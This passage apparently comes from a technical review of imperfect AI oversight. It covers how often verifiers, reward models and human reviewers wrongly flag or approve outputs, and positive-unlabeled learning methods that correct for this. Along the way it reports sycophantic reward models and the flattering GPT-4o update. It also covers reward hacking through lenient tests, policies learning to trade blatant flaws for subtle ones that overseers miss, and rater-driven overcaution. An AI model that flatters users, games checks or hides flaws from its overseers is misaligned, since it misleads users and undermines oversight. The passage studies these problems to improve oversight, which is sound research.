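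Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favor answers that agree with a mistaken user. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. When the researchers then selected the highest-scoring of several answers, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

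Newer evidence suggests that the bias in human choices is weaker and more uneven than early work implied. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated appropriate agreement, such as confirming a correct claim, from agreement with claims that needed correcting. They used a language model to grade answers in three datasets. For each dataset, they took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable.

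| Dataset | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | −2.3 |

(Differences are in percentage points.) The preference for agreement was often largest where agreement was appropriate, so part of it is not an error. But Chatbot Arena users strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, while the annotators behind Community Alignment, a dataset collected in five countries to study differences in values, slightly favoured pushback. This fits the conjecture about prompt authors, since Chatbot Arena users judge answers to their own prompts, but the datasets differ in many other ways. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the direction of the error depends partly on who judges and what they are instructed to do.

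User feedback contributed to a public failure in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users in a small trial seemed to like it. In this case, vague concerns from a few experts were better evidence than approval from many users.

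OpenAI also remarks that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". That supports trusting disapproval, but the company gives no error rate, and the bias that leads users to approve of flattering answers can also lead them to disapprove of honest ones. A model trained only on thumbs-down ratings would still learn to avoid telling users they were wrong. Trusting only disapproval protects against careless approvals much better than against a bias that affects both kinds of rating.

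### Good answers that reviewers flag

Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions to test how people judge unwelcome corrections. Crowdworkers chose between an answer that explained why the user was wrong and a persuasive one that agreed with the user. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. These workers had not written the prompts and could not look anything up, so their mistakes probably came more from not knowing the facts than from disliking being corrected. The test was also demanding, because the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096.

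A preference model trained partly on human judgements rated the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, it usually won, though the sycophantic answer still won 45 percent of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Each time the sycophantic answer won, the model marked down a correct answer, even if a comparison is not strictly a flag.

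The figures from Wen and colleagues imply that mistaken flags were common too. The share of all verdicts that are wrong is an average of a and f, weighted by the numbers of bad and good answers. Before training with the task-specific reward model, 42.9 percent of reading verdicts were wrong, but the mistaken approval rate, a, was 41.0 percent, so f must have been above 42.9 percent. If half the answers were correct, f was about 45 percent. The same calculation gives about 35 percent for the other reading experiment. These estimates are rough because Wen and colleagues calculated a only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

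With a = 0.41, f = 0.45 and half of the answers bad, a flag and an approval would each be right about 57 percent of the time, so there would be no reason to trust flags more. Part of the problem is that the study counted reviewers who said they were unsure as disagreeing with the model. A developer who did the same in training would count unsure reviewers as having flagged the answer.

Reviewers can doubt correct answers. In one experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers instead of for high scores from a reward model. Accuracy rose, but on the reading task the explanations were often unconvincing, and reviewers tended to choose "unsure". Raters can also prefer evasive answers to direct ones, which adds to models' overcaution.

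Giving reviewers an AI assistant changes both how often they miss errors and how often they flag correct work. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained "critic" models at OpenAI to point out problems in code. The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, and they found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". They also flagged bugs that did not exist, which could lead a reviewer to flag correct code. Reviewers working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

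More recent work has looked at what the assistant should show. *Confirmation bias* (2025) stresses how hard it is to help people judge an AI that is usually right but not always. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims with different kinds of AI help. Most kinds improved their accuracy when the assistant's verdict was correct. Showing only the evidence the assistant had found also helped in those cases, and made no detectable difference to accuracy when the verdict was wrong. A debate between opposing arguments did no detectable harm when the verdict was wrong, but it also didn't help when the verdict was correct. For code, the equivalent of showing evidence would be to give the reviewer an input on which the program supposedly fails, so that they can run it before deciding whether to flag.

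## In which direction do automated checkers err?

Automated checkers err in both directions, and a checker's technology doesn't reliably predict which mistake it makes more often. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the direction depends on what the checker checks and who built it. Programs that compare an answer with a key mostly err by rejecting good answers, while test suites and language models acting as judges mostly err by approving bad ones, though each group has exceptions.

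### Comparing an answer with a key

In mathematics training, the verifier is usually a program that extracts the model's final answer and compares it with a stored answer. A wrong answer rarely matches the stored one by chance, so approvals are reliable. But a correct answer can take many forms, and the program recognises only those its author planned for. It may reject "180 minutes" because the stored answer is "3 hours".

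Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular programs of this kind on a strong reasoning model's answers to questions from four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o supplied the reference verdicts, which closely matched human ones on a sample of 1,000. More than 99 percent of the programs' approvals were right. However, they approved only 86 percent of the correct answers on average, so the mistaken flag rate, f, was about 14 percent. It was 22 percent on one of the harder datasets and above 40 percent on general science questions. (Papers report these results as precision, the share of approvals that are right, and recall, the share of good outputs approved, or 1 − f.)

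*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined answers that an automated checker had rejected. A model answered each of about 250,000 mathematics problems four times, and a standard program rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two other language models rechecked these, and both judged 87,000 (38.5 percent) to be correct. A manual review of 200 of those 87,000 found only one wrong answer. The most common cause of these mistaken rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the answer key, followed by formatting and notation.

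The 38.5 percent is the share of flags that were wrong, whereas f is the share of correct answers that were flagged. If the program rightly approved nearly all of the other 770,000 or so answers, f was only about 10 percent. Even at that rate, more than a third of the flags were wrong because most of the answers were correct. If this program's approvals were as reliable as those that Huang and colleagues measured, they deserved more trust than its flags.

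Small choices in how a checker is set up can greatly change how often it rejects correct answers. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that gave four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers the same set of answers, each rewritten but mathematically equivalent to the answer key. One configuration accepted 53.8 percent of them and another accepted 95.2 percent. The audit also found that one checker wrongly accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more.

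### Running tests

Test suites tend to err towards approval because they cover only some of the possible inputs. These errors are systematic because, as Zhang (2026) points out in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, a weak suite approves the same wrong program every time it appears.

Mistaken approvals are hard to count because the tests used to find them can also be wrong. MBPP is a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. According to Gupta and Joshi, Zhang found that the original tests approved 15.3 percent of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong. The larger set had mistakenly rejected the rest, so relying on it would have roughly doubled the count of mistaken approvals.

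Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined data that had been used to train an open coding agent. The agent's developers had kept each patch (a proposed change to a program) because it passed the task's tests. Rajan ran 873 patches that differed from the reference fix, and 19.4 percent of them gave a different result from the reference in a case that the task described. Many of these differences were harmless. A language model judged 6.9 percent of the 873 patches to be wrong, and a second model's stricter review would raise that figure to about 10 percent.

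Adding tests can make a checker err in the other direction, by rejecting correct programs. When Rajan had a language model write new tests to catch known wrong patches, 61.9 percent of those tests failed on the reference fix, which was correct. Tests written by people can also be too strict, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed. A developer can find many overly strict tests by running each new test on a program known to be correct. Lenient tests are harder to find because there are endless wrong programs they might accept.

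Even a formal proof checker has a version of this problem. Gupta and Joshi note that it certifies only that a proof establishes a formal statement. Someone must first translate the original problem into that statement, and if the translation is wrong, the checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

### Asking a model to judge

Language models can judge answers that no simple rule covers, but they tend to err toward approval. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that a model judge approved 33.6 percent of wrong answers and flagged 16.2 percent of correct ones. An answer-matching rule flagged 10.4 percent of the correct answers and approved no wrong ones. Judges that grade answers against a list of criteria also tend to err toward approval. Measured against the verdicts of a panel of stronger models, one weak judge had 19.8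 percent mistaken approvals and 4.4 percent mistaken flags on science questions. One reason is that a judge may respond to how an answer looks or sounds instead of whether it is correct.

Training a model to verify answers can change which way it errs. For *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), experts labeled answers to about 4,000 advanced questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Models trained as verifiers were the most accurate overall but missed some correct answers. General-purpose models accepted unusual phrasing more often but were also more likely to approve wrong answers.

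Reward models can err in either direction. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) tested three, two on school mathematics problems and one on code, using a threshold to turn each score into a verdict of right or wrong. AceMath-7B-RM approved 2.0 percent of wrong answers and rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones.

The last column of the table below gives the share of bad outputs, b, above which, by Bayes' rule, a flag is more likely to be right than an approval.

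| Checker and task | Mistaken approval rate (a) | Mistaken flag rate (f) | Flags more reliable when b is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-matching rule, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | Never |
| Model judge, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 44% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, school mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 78% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM, school mathematics | 21.6% | 32.4% | 53% |
| RM-Mistral-7B, code | 53.0% | 23.3% | 46% |

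If 30 percent of the answers were bad, AceMath-7B-RM would be right 99 percent of the time when it approved an answer, but only 52 percent of the time when it flagged one. A developer who trusted its flags and doubted its approvals would discard the more reliable evidence.

The reward models' figures are less certain for two reasons. First, El Mansouri and colleagues created the wrong answers artificially, by changing numbers in correct solutions or adding bugs to correct code, and a policy's own mistakes may be more plausible and harder to catch. Second, the direction of a reward model's errors depends partly on the threshold people choose, since a higher threshold makes its verdicts stricter.

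### Measuring one-sidedness

Xu and colleagues define one-sided verifiability by the share of flagged outputs that are bad and the share of approved outputs that are bad, but they set no cut-off for either. They measured both shares and the catch rate. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, before they trained it.

| Benchmark | Checker | Flags that were right | Approvals that were wrong | Catch rate |
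|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO (programming) | Public tests | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Public tests | 100% | 24.0% | 89.2% |
| CodeContests (programming) | Public tests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Format and domain rules | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | The model itself | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

The 100 percent figure for code follows from Xu and colleagues' definition of a correct program as one that passes the full test suite, which includes the public tests. Any program that failed a public test therefore counted as bad, even if the test was faulty. The result shows that flags are perfect when every test is right, but not how often every test is right.

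On the three programming benchmarks, the share of approvals that were wrong varied mainly with how hard the problems were. Public tests caught about nine in ten bad programs on both TACO and CodeContests, but the published figures imply that about 94 percent of the model's programs were bad on TACO, compared with 75 percent on CodeContests. As a result, the bad programs that the tests missed on TACO outnumbered the good ones.

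In each ZebraLogic puzzle, the model uses clues to fill in a table showing which features belong to which house. The checker confirms that the table has the right shape and contains only allowed entries, but it doesn't compare the table with the clues or the correct answer. A correctly formatted table therefore passes even if it contradicts every clue. Like the answer-matching programs, this checker follows fixed rules, but it errs in the opposite direction, accepting wrong answers, because its rules cover only necessary conditions for a correct answer.

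On OlympiadBench, the same model wrote and checked the answers. Its instructions for checking were to look for specific mathematical errors, ignore gaps in rigour, and approve when unsure. These instructions probably explain much of the result, since a judge that flags only errors it can demonstrate will seldom flag a good answer but miss many bad ones.

The three percentages for OlympiadBench are enough to reconstruct what happened to 1,000 answers:

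| | Flagged | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 62 | 433 | 495 |
| Good answers | 3 | 502 | 505 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

A judge whose flags are reliable can still flag few answers. In this case, a developer would have to check 1,000 answers to get 62 correct flags, while seven times as many bad answers passed. The errors a cautious judge finds may also be the most obvious ones, leaving the policy with little information about its subtler mistakes. When Xu and colleagues trained models using flags alone, the advantage over ordinary training was smallest on this benchmark and disappeared for the larger of their two models.

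The table implies that the checker wrongly flagged only about 0.5 percent of good answers (f). But if only 10 percent of answers were bad and the error rates stayed the same, about 72 percent of its flags would be right, instead of 95.8 percent. Any checker can raise that share by flagging less. If it flagged only blank answers, for example, its flags would almost never be wrong. So a claim that a checker's flags are trustworthy means little unless we also know what share of bad answers it catches.

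### Error rates change during training

Most of these measurements use a fixed set of outputs, but training changes the outputs the checker sees. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how this might affect judges by having 15 language models check one another's answers without an answer key. Stronger models made errors that were harder to detect. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite from the study, the catch rate fell from 68 to 17 percent as the answering model became stronger, so *a*, the share of errors missed, rose from 32 to 83 percent.

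Mistaken flags depended more on the problem. The judges flagged 49.0 percent of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 percent of those to the easiest quarter. This weakens the case for trusting flags more on hard prompts, which assumed that f, the share of correct answers flagged, was the same everywhere. Suppose a policy fails on 90 percent of hard problems, and a judge flags half of its bad answers and 49 percent of its good ones. About 90 percent of the judge's flags will be right, which is about the same as if the flags were assigned at random.

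Answer-matching programs can also become less reliable as models improve. Huang and colleagues found that one popular program missed 8 percent of the correct answers from two reasoning models, and a smaller share of those from weaker models. They attribute this to stronger models solving harder problems, whose answers are more complicated and harder for rules to match. *TinyV* tracked mistaken flags during training itself. By the end, about half of the training problems had produced at least one. That cumulative count can only rise, so it does not show that f increased. Mistaken flags affected about 20 percent of all answers on average.

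Those comparisons of strong and weak models suggest how errors might change as one model learns, but they do not measure it. Xu and colleagues come closer, with figures from before and after training on CodeContests. Ordinary GRPO raised the share of correct programs from 25 to 37 percent. If the public tests had kept catching the same proportion of bad programs, only about 13 percent of approvals would have been wrong after training. Instead, the share of wrong approvals rose above its original 20.7 percent. That implies that the share of bad programs that passed (a) increased from about 9 percent to more than 15 percent, although the tests were the same. After training on flags alone, the share of wrong approvals fell to 16.6 percent, and the tests caught a slightly larger proportion of bad programs.

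Mistaken approvals do not always become more common during training. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhang found no increase over 800 training steps on MBPP. They also describe a study in which judges scored medical answers against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not actually meet rose from 39 to 65 percent during training, but there was no such trend with a strong judge. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring how often a checker wrongly approves and wrongly rejects the policy's own outputs, both at the start and at the end of training.

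## How can a classifier or reward model learn when only the flags are trusted?

Some overseers rarely flag good outputs but approve many bad ones. A classifier trained on their verdicts in the usual way, with flagged outputs labeled bad and approved ones labeled good, learns to predict which outputs the overseer will flag, so it misses whatever the overseer misses. Positive-unlabeled learning instead treats flagged outputs as confirmed "positives" (here, bad outputs) and approved ones as unlabeled, and tries to estimate the chance that an output is bad. One minus that estimate can serve as a reward.

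### Dividing by the catch rate

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, worked with a database where biologists had recorded which proteins belonged, but nobody had listed the ones that didn't. Applying their method to verdicts requires assuming that the overseer never flags a good output, so the mistaken flag rate, f, is zero. It also requires assuming that the overseer is equally likely to flag any bad output, whatever the output's features.

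Let x stand for those features. An output draws a flag only if it is bad and the overseer catches it, so

P(flag | x) = P(bad | x) × catch rate

and therefore

P(bad | x) = P(flag | x) / catch rate

Suppose a classifier trained on past verdicts gives an output a 30 percent chance of being flagged, and the catch rate is 50 percent. The output's chance of being bad is then 0.3/0.5, or 60 percent. Of 100 such outputs, 60 would be bad. The overseer would flag 30 of these and approve the other 30, along with the 40 good outputs. An approved output of this kind therefore has a 30/70, or 43 percent, chance of being bad.

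Elkan and Noto use that last figure to train a new classifier. Each approved output of this kind enters the training data twice, as a bad example with weight 0.43 and as a good example with weight 0.57. Each flagged output enters once, as a bad example with full weight.

Dividing every score by the same catch rate doesn't change their order, so a classifier that predicts flags ranks outputs just as well without the correction. The correction matters when the developer needs a probability, as in the earlier example of blocking any output with more than a 4.8 percent chance of being bad. Without it, the developer would allow an output with a 3 percent chance of being flagged, even though a 50 percent catch rate means that output has a 6 percent chance of being bad.

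A developer can find the catch rate by asking experts to recheck a random sample of outputs. Elkan and Noto instead estimate it by averaging the classifier's predicted chance of a flag across flagged outputs it did not train on. If an output's features show that it is certainly bad, its chance of a flag equals the catch rate. In a simulation with a true catch rate of 20 percent, this method gave 19.3 percent from only 20 labeled examples.

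The estimated catch rate is too low when good and bad outputs can share the same features. In an extreme case, all outputs look alike and each has a 60 percent chance of being bad. If the true catch rate is 50 percent, the classifier would predict a 30 percent chance of a flag for each one. The average prediction over flagged outputs would also be 30 percent, so the developer would estimate a 30 percent catch rate and conclude that every output was certainly bad.

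### Measuring mistakes without confirmed good outputs

In 2014, du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama, in *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed how to calculate a classifier's error rate without any confirmed good examples. The calculation needs the share of bad outputs, b, and two figures that a developer can observe: m, the share of flagged outputs that the classifier calls good, and r, the share of all outputs that it calls bad. Then

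error rate = 2bm + r − b

Suppose 40 percent of outputs are bad, and the classifier misses 10 percent of the flagged outputs and calls 45 percent of all outputs bad. If the flagged outputs are typical of bad ones, it misses 10 percent of all bad outputs, which is 4 percent of the total. It catches the other bad outputs, which are 36 percent of the total, so the remaining 9 percent that it calls bad must be good. Its error rate is 4 + 9 = 13 percent, which matches the formula.

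Training a classifier requires a loss, a penalty that grows as its estimate moves away from the truth. Let L(bad) be the penalty for an estimate if the output is really bad, and L(good) the penalty for the same estimate if the output is really good. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, give a general version of the calculation for such losses:

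risk = b × (mean L(bad) over flagged outputs) + (mean L(good) over all outputs) − b × (mean L(good) over flagged outputs)

Here, "risk" means the classifier's average loss measured against the true labels. The first term is the loss on bad outputs, estimated from the flagged ones. The second term is the loss from treating every output as good, and the third subtracts the part of that loss that comes from bad outputs. Researchers call this estimate unbiased because, for a fixed classifier, it is right on average. "All outputs" has to include the flagged ones. If a developer used only the approved outputs, the pool would contain too few bad ones and the third term would subtract too much.

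The formula also needs a reasonable value for b. Du Plessis and colleagues showed that using a wrong value gives mistakes on bad outputs a weight of

2 × (assumed b) − (true b)

If the true share of bad outputs is 40 percent and the developer assumes 20 percent, this weight is zero, so training does not reward the classifier for catching them. If the developer assumes an even lower share, training rewards the classifier for missing them. A rough estimate is good enough when most outputs are bad but not when few are, so the method becomes harder to use as a policy improves.

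### Why the estimated loss can fall below zero

Modern reward models are large enough to memorise their training examples, and doing so lowers their estimated risk because of the subtraction in the risk formula. Suppose 400 of 1,000 outputs are bad and 200 of those are flagged. A network memorises the flagged outputs and gives each a 99.9999 percent chance of being bad, and gives every other output a 10 percent chance. With the usual logarithmic loss, L(good) is about 13.8 for each flagged output and 0.1 for each of the others.

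The mean of L(good) over all outputs is then about 2.85, and the formula subtracts 0.4 × 13.8, or 5.53. L(bad) is almost zero for the flagged outputs, so the estimated risk is about −2.7, even though a true loss can't be negative. This network would miss all 200 of the bad outputs that the overseer missed, yet training would lower the estimate further by increasing the network's confidence on the flagged examples.

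The last two terms of the formula together estimate the loss on good outputs, which can't be below zero. Kiryo and colleagues therefore set a floor:

risk = b × (mean L(bad) over flagged outputs) + max{0, (mean L(good) over all outputs) − b × (mean L(good) over flagged outputs)}

Training proceeds in small batches of examples. When the part inside the brackets is negative for a batch, their algorithm takes a step in the opposite direction, which undoes some of the memorising.

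They tested this by training a network to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 confirmed even digits and 59,900 unlabeled ones. Without the floor, the estimated loss on the training data became negative while the true loss on new digits stopped improving. With the floor, the network had a lower final loss on new digits than either the network without it or one trained on 100 even and 50 odd digits with correct labels. The floor makes the estimate slightly too high on average, but this bias shrinks quickly as the data grows. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) develops another non-negative estimate for cases where one class is much rarer and the unlabeled pool contains positives that look like negatives.

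### When flags can be wrong too

In 2013, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, derived losses for labels with random errors in both directions. For an overseer with known error rates, the corrected loss for a flagged output is

[(1 − f) × L(bad) − a × L(good)] / J

and for an approved output it is

[(1 − a) × L(good) − f × L(bad)] / J

where a is the mistaken approval rate and J = 1 − a − f, which must be positive. These losses are right on average. The overseer flags a bad output with probability 1 − a and approves it with probability a. If we average the two losses using those probabilities, the L(good) terms cancel and L(bad) remains. For a good output, the L(bad) terms cancel and L(good) remains.

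The table applies the formulas to three overseers: one that never flags good outputs, the hypothetical one from the discussion of Bayes' rule, and the reward model AceMath-7B-RM, which rejected 39.2 percent of correct answers.

| Overseer | a | f | Loss for a flag | Loss for an approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistaken flags | 0.50 | 0 | 2.00 L(bad) − 1.00 L(good) | 1.00 L(good) |
| Invented example | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1.73 L(bad) − 0.73 L(good) | 1.09 L(good) − 0.09 L(bad) |
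| AceMath-7B-RM | 0.02 | 0.392 | 1.03 L(bad) − 0.03 L(good) | 1.67 L(good) − 0.67 L(bad) |

In the first row, flags are fully trusted. Approved outputs still count as good, but the loss on flagged outputs corrects for the bad ones among them. Each flagged output counts as bad twice, once for itself and once for a similar bad output that the overseer approved. Subtracting L(good) cancels the penalty that the approved one wrongly added. Averaged over all outputs, this loss equals the unbiased risk for flagged and unlabeled data, so positive-unlabeled learning is the special case in which f is zero.

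For AceMath-7B-RM, the approvals get the larger weights. With these losses, the measured error rates determine which kind of verdict to trust, so a developer doesn't need to decide in advance.

Natarajan and colleagues also proved a simpler rule for classifiers that only have to decide whether an output is more likely bad than good. The rule multiplies the ordinary loss by 1 + a − f for flags and by 1 − a + f for approvals. For the invented overseer, those weights are 1.35 and 0.65, so a flag should count about twice as much as an approval. For AceMath-7B-RM, an approval should instead count about 2.2 times as much as a flag.

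The corrected losses become unstable when verdicts carry little information. If a = 0.5 and f = 0.4, then J = 0.1 and the loss for a flag is 6 L(bad) − 5 L(good). With weights that large, a few unlucky verdicts can change the result. The methods can still tolerate many errors if there is enough data. On one artificial dataset, Natarajan and colleagues reached more than 88 percent accuracy with 40 percent of the labels wrong.

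### Why paired comparisons have only one error rate

When a reviewer picks the better of two answers, the only possible mistake is to pick the wrong one. Which answer appears first is arbitrary, so there is no separate rate for mistaken flags and mistaken approvals, only a flip rate, ε. Putting a = f = ε into the losses above gives

[(1 − ε) × L(A beats B) − ε × L(B beats A)] / (1 − 2ε)

for a pair in which the reviewer chose A. Developers can apply this kind of correction to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs without a separate reward model. Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, cite the "provably robust DPO" of Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) as one of several methods for symmetric flips.

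Converting separate verdicts into comparisons discards the information that one-sided trust depends on. Suppose a reviewer approves bad answers with probability a and flags good ones with probability f. Given a pair of answers, the reviewer judges each one but reports only a preference, choosing an approved answer over a flagged one and picking at random if both get the same verdict. When one answer is good and the other bad, the reviewer chooses the bad one with probability (a + f)/2. That probability is 22.5 percent for a reviewer with a = 0.4 and f = 0.05, and also for one with a = 0.05 and f = 0.4, even though the first reviewer's flags are much more reliable and the second's approvals are.

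A "both bad" button would restore some of this information. If 40 percent of answers are bad and the two answers in a pair are independent, both are bad in 16 percent of pairs. A forced choice turns one of them into a winner, which a method such as KTO would reinforce. With the button, a reviewer with a = 0.4 and f = 0.05 would flag both answers in 36 percent of pairs where both are bad, and in only 0.25 percent of pairs where both are good. Both rates assume that the reviewer's mistakes on the two answers are independent, which is unlikely if the answers contain the same hidden flaw.

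The button would also give a reward model a threshold between good and bad answers, which comparisons don't provide. It would not help when both answers are bad but look good.

### Where the error rates come from

The corrections need values for a, f or b, and the overall flag rate alone isn't enough to determine them. That rate is b(1 − a) + (1 − b)f, one equation with three unknowns. A flag rate of 27 percent could come from an overseer with a = 0.4 and f = 0.05 judging a policy whose outputs are 40 percent bad, or from an overseer that flags 27 percent of outputs at random.

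The most direct solution is to recheck a random sample, provided the recheck is accurate. Otherwise, the error rates can be estimated from the outputs' features. In *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015), Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues do this using a classifier's predicted probabilities. An output that is certainly good is flagged with probability f, and one that is certainly bad with probability 1 − a. All other outputs fall between these two values. If the predictions range from 0.05 to 0.60, then f is 0.05 and a is 0.40. If 27 percent of outputs are flagged, the share that are bad, b, is (0.27 − 0.05)/0.55, or 40 percent.

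Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, worked out when the labels determine the error rates. One condition is that the share of flags that are wrong plus the share of approvals that are wrong is less than 1. Without it, a developer could swap "good" and "bad" throughout and explain the data equally well.

The other condition is "mutual irreducibility", which means that the good outputs can't be described as a mixture of the bad outputs and something else, or vice versa. In practice, some kinds of output must be almost always good and others almost always bad.

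Programs may not meet this condition. If no visible feature can rule out a hidden bug, even the safest-looking programs might have a 20 percent chance of being bad. With a = 0.4 and f = 0.05, the lowest chance of a flag would then be 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.16, and the developer would wrongly conclude that f was 0.16. An overseer with f = 0.16 could produce the same verdicts if fewer of the programs it judged were bad. Blanchard and colleagues choose the explanation that attributes as much as possible to wrong labels, so with enough data their method may overstate an overseer's error rates but won't understate them.

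How the flags were collected also matters. A complete log of outputs and verdicts gives the overall flag rate, but a separate file of user complaints does not. Elkan and Noto point out that b cannot be identified from separate collections of confirmed and unlabeled examples. Assuming an additional condition such as irreducibility makes b identifiable, but the estimate then depends on whether that condition holds.

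Menon and colleagues found that a learner can minimise balanced error without knowing the error rates. Balanced error is the average of the share of bad outputs that the classifier misses and the share of good outputs that it wrongly calls bad. Without the error rates, the learner can also maximise AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad output gets a worse score than a randomly chosen good one. A developer who only needs to rank outputs therefore doesn't need to estimate a and f, as long as the overseer's errors are random.

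### Blatant and subtle flaws

All the corrections so far fail if the overseer catches some kinds of flaw more often than others. Suppose half of the bad outputs have blatant flaws, which the overseer catches 90 percent of the time, and the other half have subtle flaws, which it catches 10 percent of the time. The average catch rate is 50 percent. An output with a subtle flaw is certainly bad, but the overseer has only a 10 percent chance of flagging it. Dividing that by the average catch rate gives the output only a 20 percent chance of being bad.

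A blatantly bad output would score 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. No probability can exceed 1, so a developer who sees this score can tell that the catch rate varies. The variation is much harder to notice if the developer estimates the catch rate from flagged outputs, as Elkan and Noto do. Nine in ten flagged outputs have blatant flaws, so the estimate is 82 percent. The blatant output then scores 1.10, which looks like a small estimation error, and the subtle one scores only 0.12.

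Catching blatant flaws more often than subtle ones also puts outputs in the wrong order. An output with a one-in-four chance of a blatant flaw has a 0.225 chance of being flagged, so it looks more than twice as bad as an output that certainly has a subtle flaw. A policy trained on these scores would be rewarded for replacing an occasional blatant flaw with a constant subtle one.

P(flag | x) is the product of two unknowns, the chance that the output is bad and the overseer's catch rate for outputs like it. Collecting more verdicts from the same overseer makes the estimate of that product more precise but doesn't separate the two factors. A 0.1 chance of a flag could mean a certain flaw that the overseer catches one time in ten, or a one-in-nine chance of a flaw that the overseer catches nine times in ten.

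Bekker and Davis (2018) studied a weaker assumption called "selected at random", which allows the catch rate to depend on an output's features. A developer who knows the catch rate for each kind of output can divide by that rate instead of the average. The subtle output then correctly scores 0.1/0.1 = 1. During training, each flagged output with a subtle flaw would count as ten bad outputs.

Such large weights make the results noisy. Among 100 outputs with subtle flaws, the overseer would flag about 10, give or take 3, so the estimated number of bad outputs would be 100, give or take 30. For 100 outputs with blatant flaws, the estimate would be 100, give or take about 3. If the overseer never catches some kind of flaw, the method can't recover it because there are no flags to reweight.

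The developer also has to learn the separate catch rates. One way is to plant known flaws and count how many of each kind the overseer catches, much as Anthropic did when it showed testers dangerous commands. But planted flaws may be easier or harder to spot than the policy's own. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* notes that existing methods must either estimate these rates for individual examples or make overly restrictive assumptions about how labels arise. It proposes a more general assumption, but some assumption is still necessary.

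### Uses in reward learning

Most applications to reward learning treat approvals, not flags, as the confirmed class. The same formulas work with "good" and "bad" swapped, but their results are only indirect evidence about learning from flags.

In *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) trained simulated robots from recordings, using an approach to reward models that Xu and Denil had developed in 2019. For each of four tasks with a robot arm, they had 8,000 recorded attempts, about a quarter of them successful. They used between 161 and 298 of the successful attempts as expert demonstrations, which served as the confirmed examples, and left all the other attempts unlabeled. They trained a reward model to recognise success, then used its scores for all the recordings as rewards to train the robot.

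On an object-sliding task, treating every unlabeled attempt as a failure gave an average score of 58. A learned reward model gave 173 without the positive-unlabeled correction and 214 with it, still short of the 312 from training on the true rewards. Performance fell on three of the four tasks when the reward model had neither the correction nor another method to prevent overfitting.

Two recent papers on language models use the idea of an unlabeled pool without the risk formula. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats a stronger model's answer to each prompt as the confirmed example and the small model's own answers as unlabeled. The small model scores its answers using the stronger model's answer as a reference, then trains towards those with higher scores. This training could go wrong if the stronger model's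 answer is poor or the small model scores its own answers badly.

*Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) treats comparisons with human verdicts as confirmed and those judged only by a language model as unlabeled. Its method reverses the language model's choice when a comparison looks too different from the confirmed ones. For a small Mistral model, this raised agreement with people on all six types of question, by 8 to 26 percentage points. For a Qwen model, it raised agreement on four types and slightly lowered it on the other two. For a third model, Llemma, agreement fell by 12 points on one type. The researchers excluded ties because the method needs a winner and a loser, so it can't use "both bad" verdicts.

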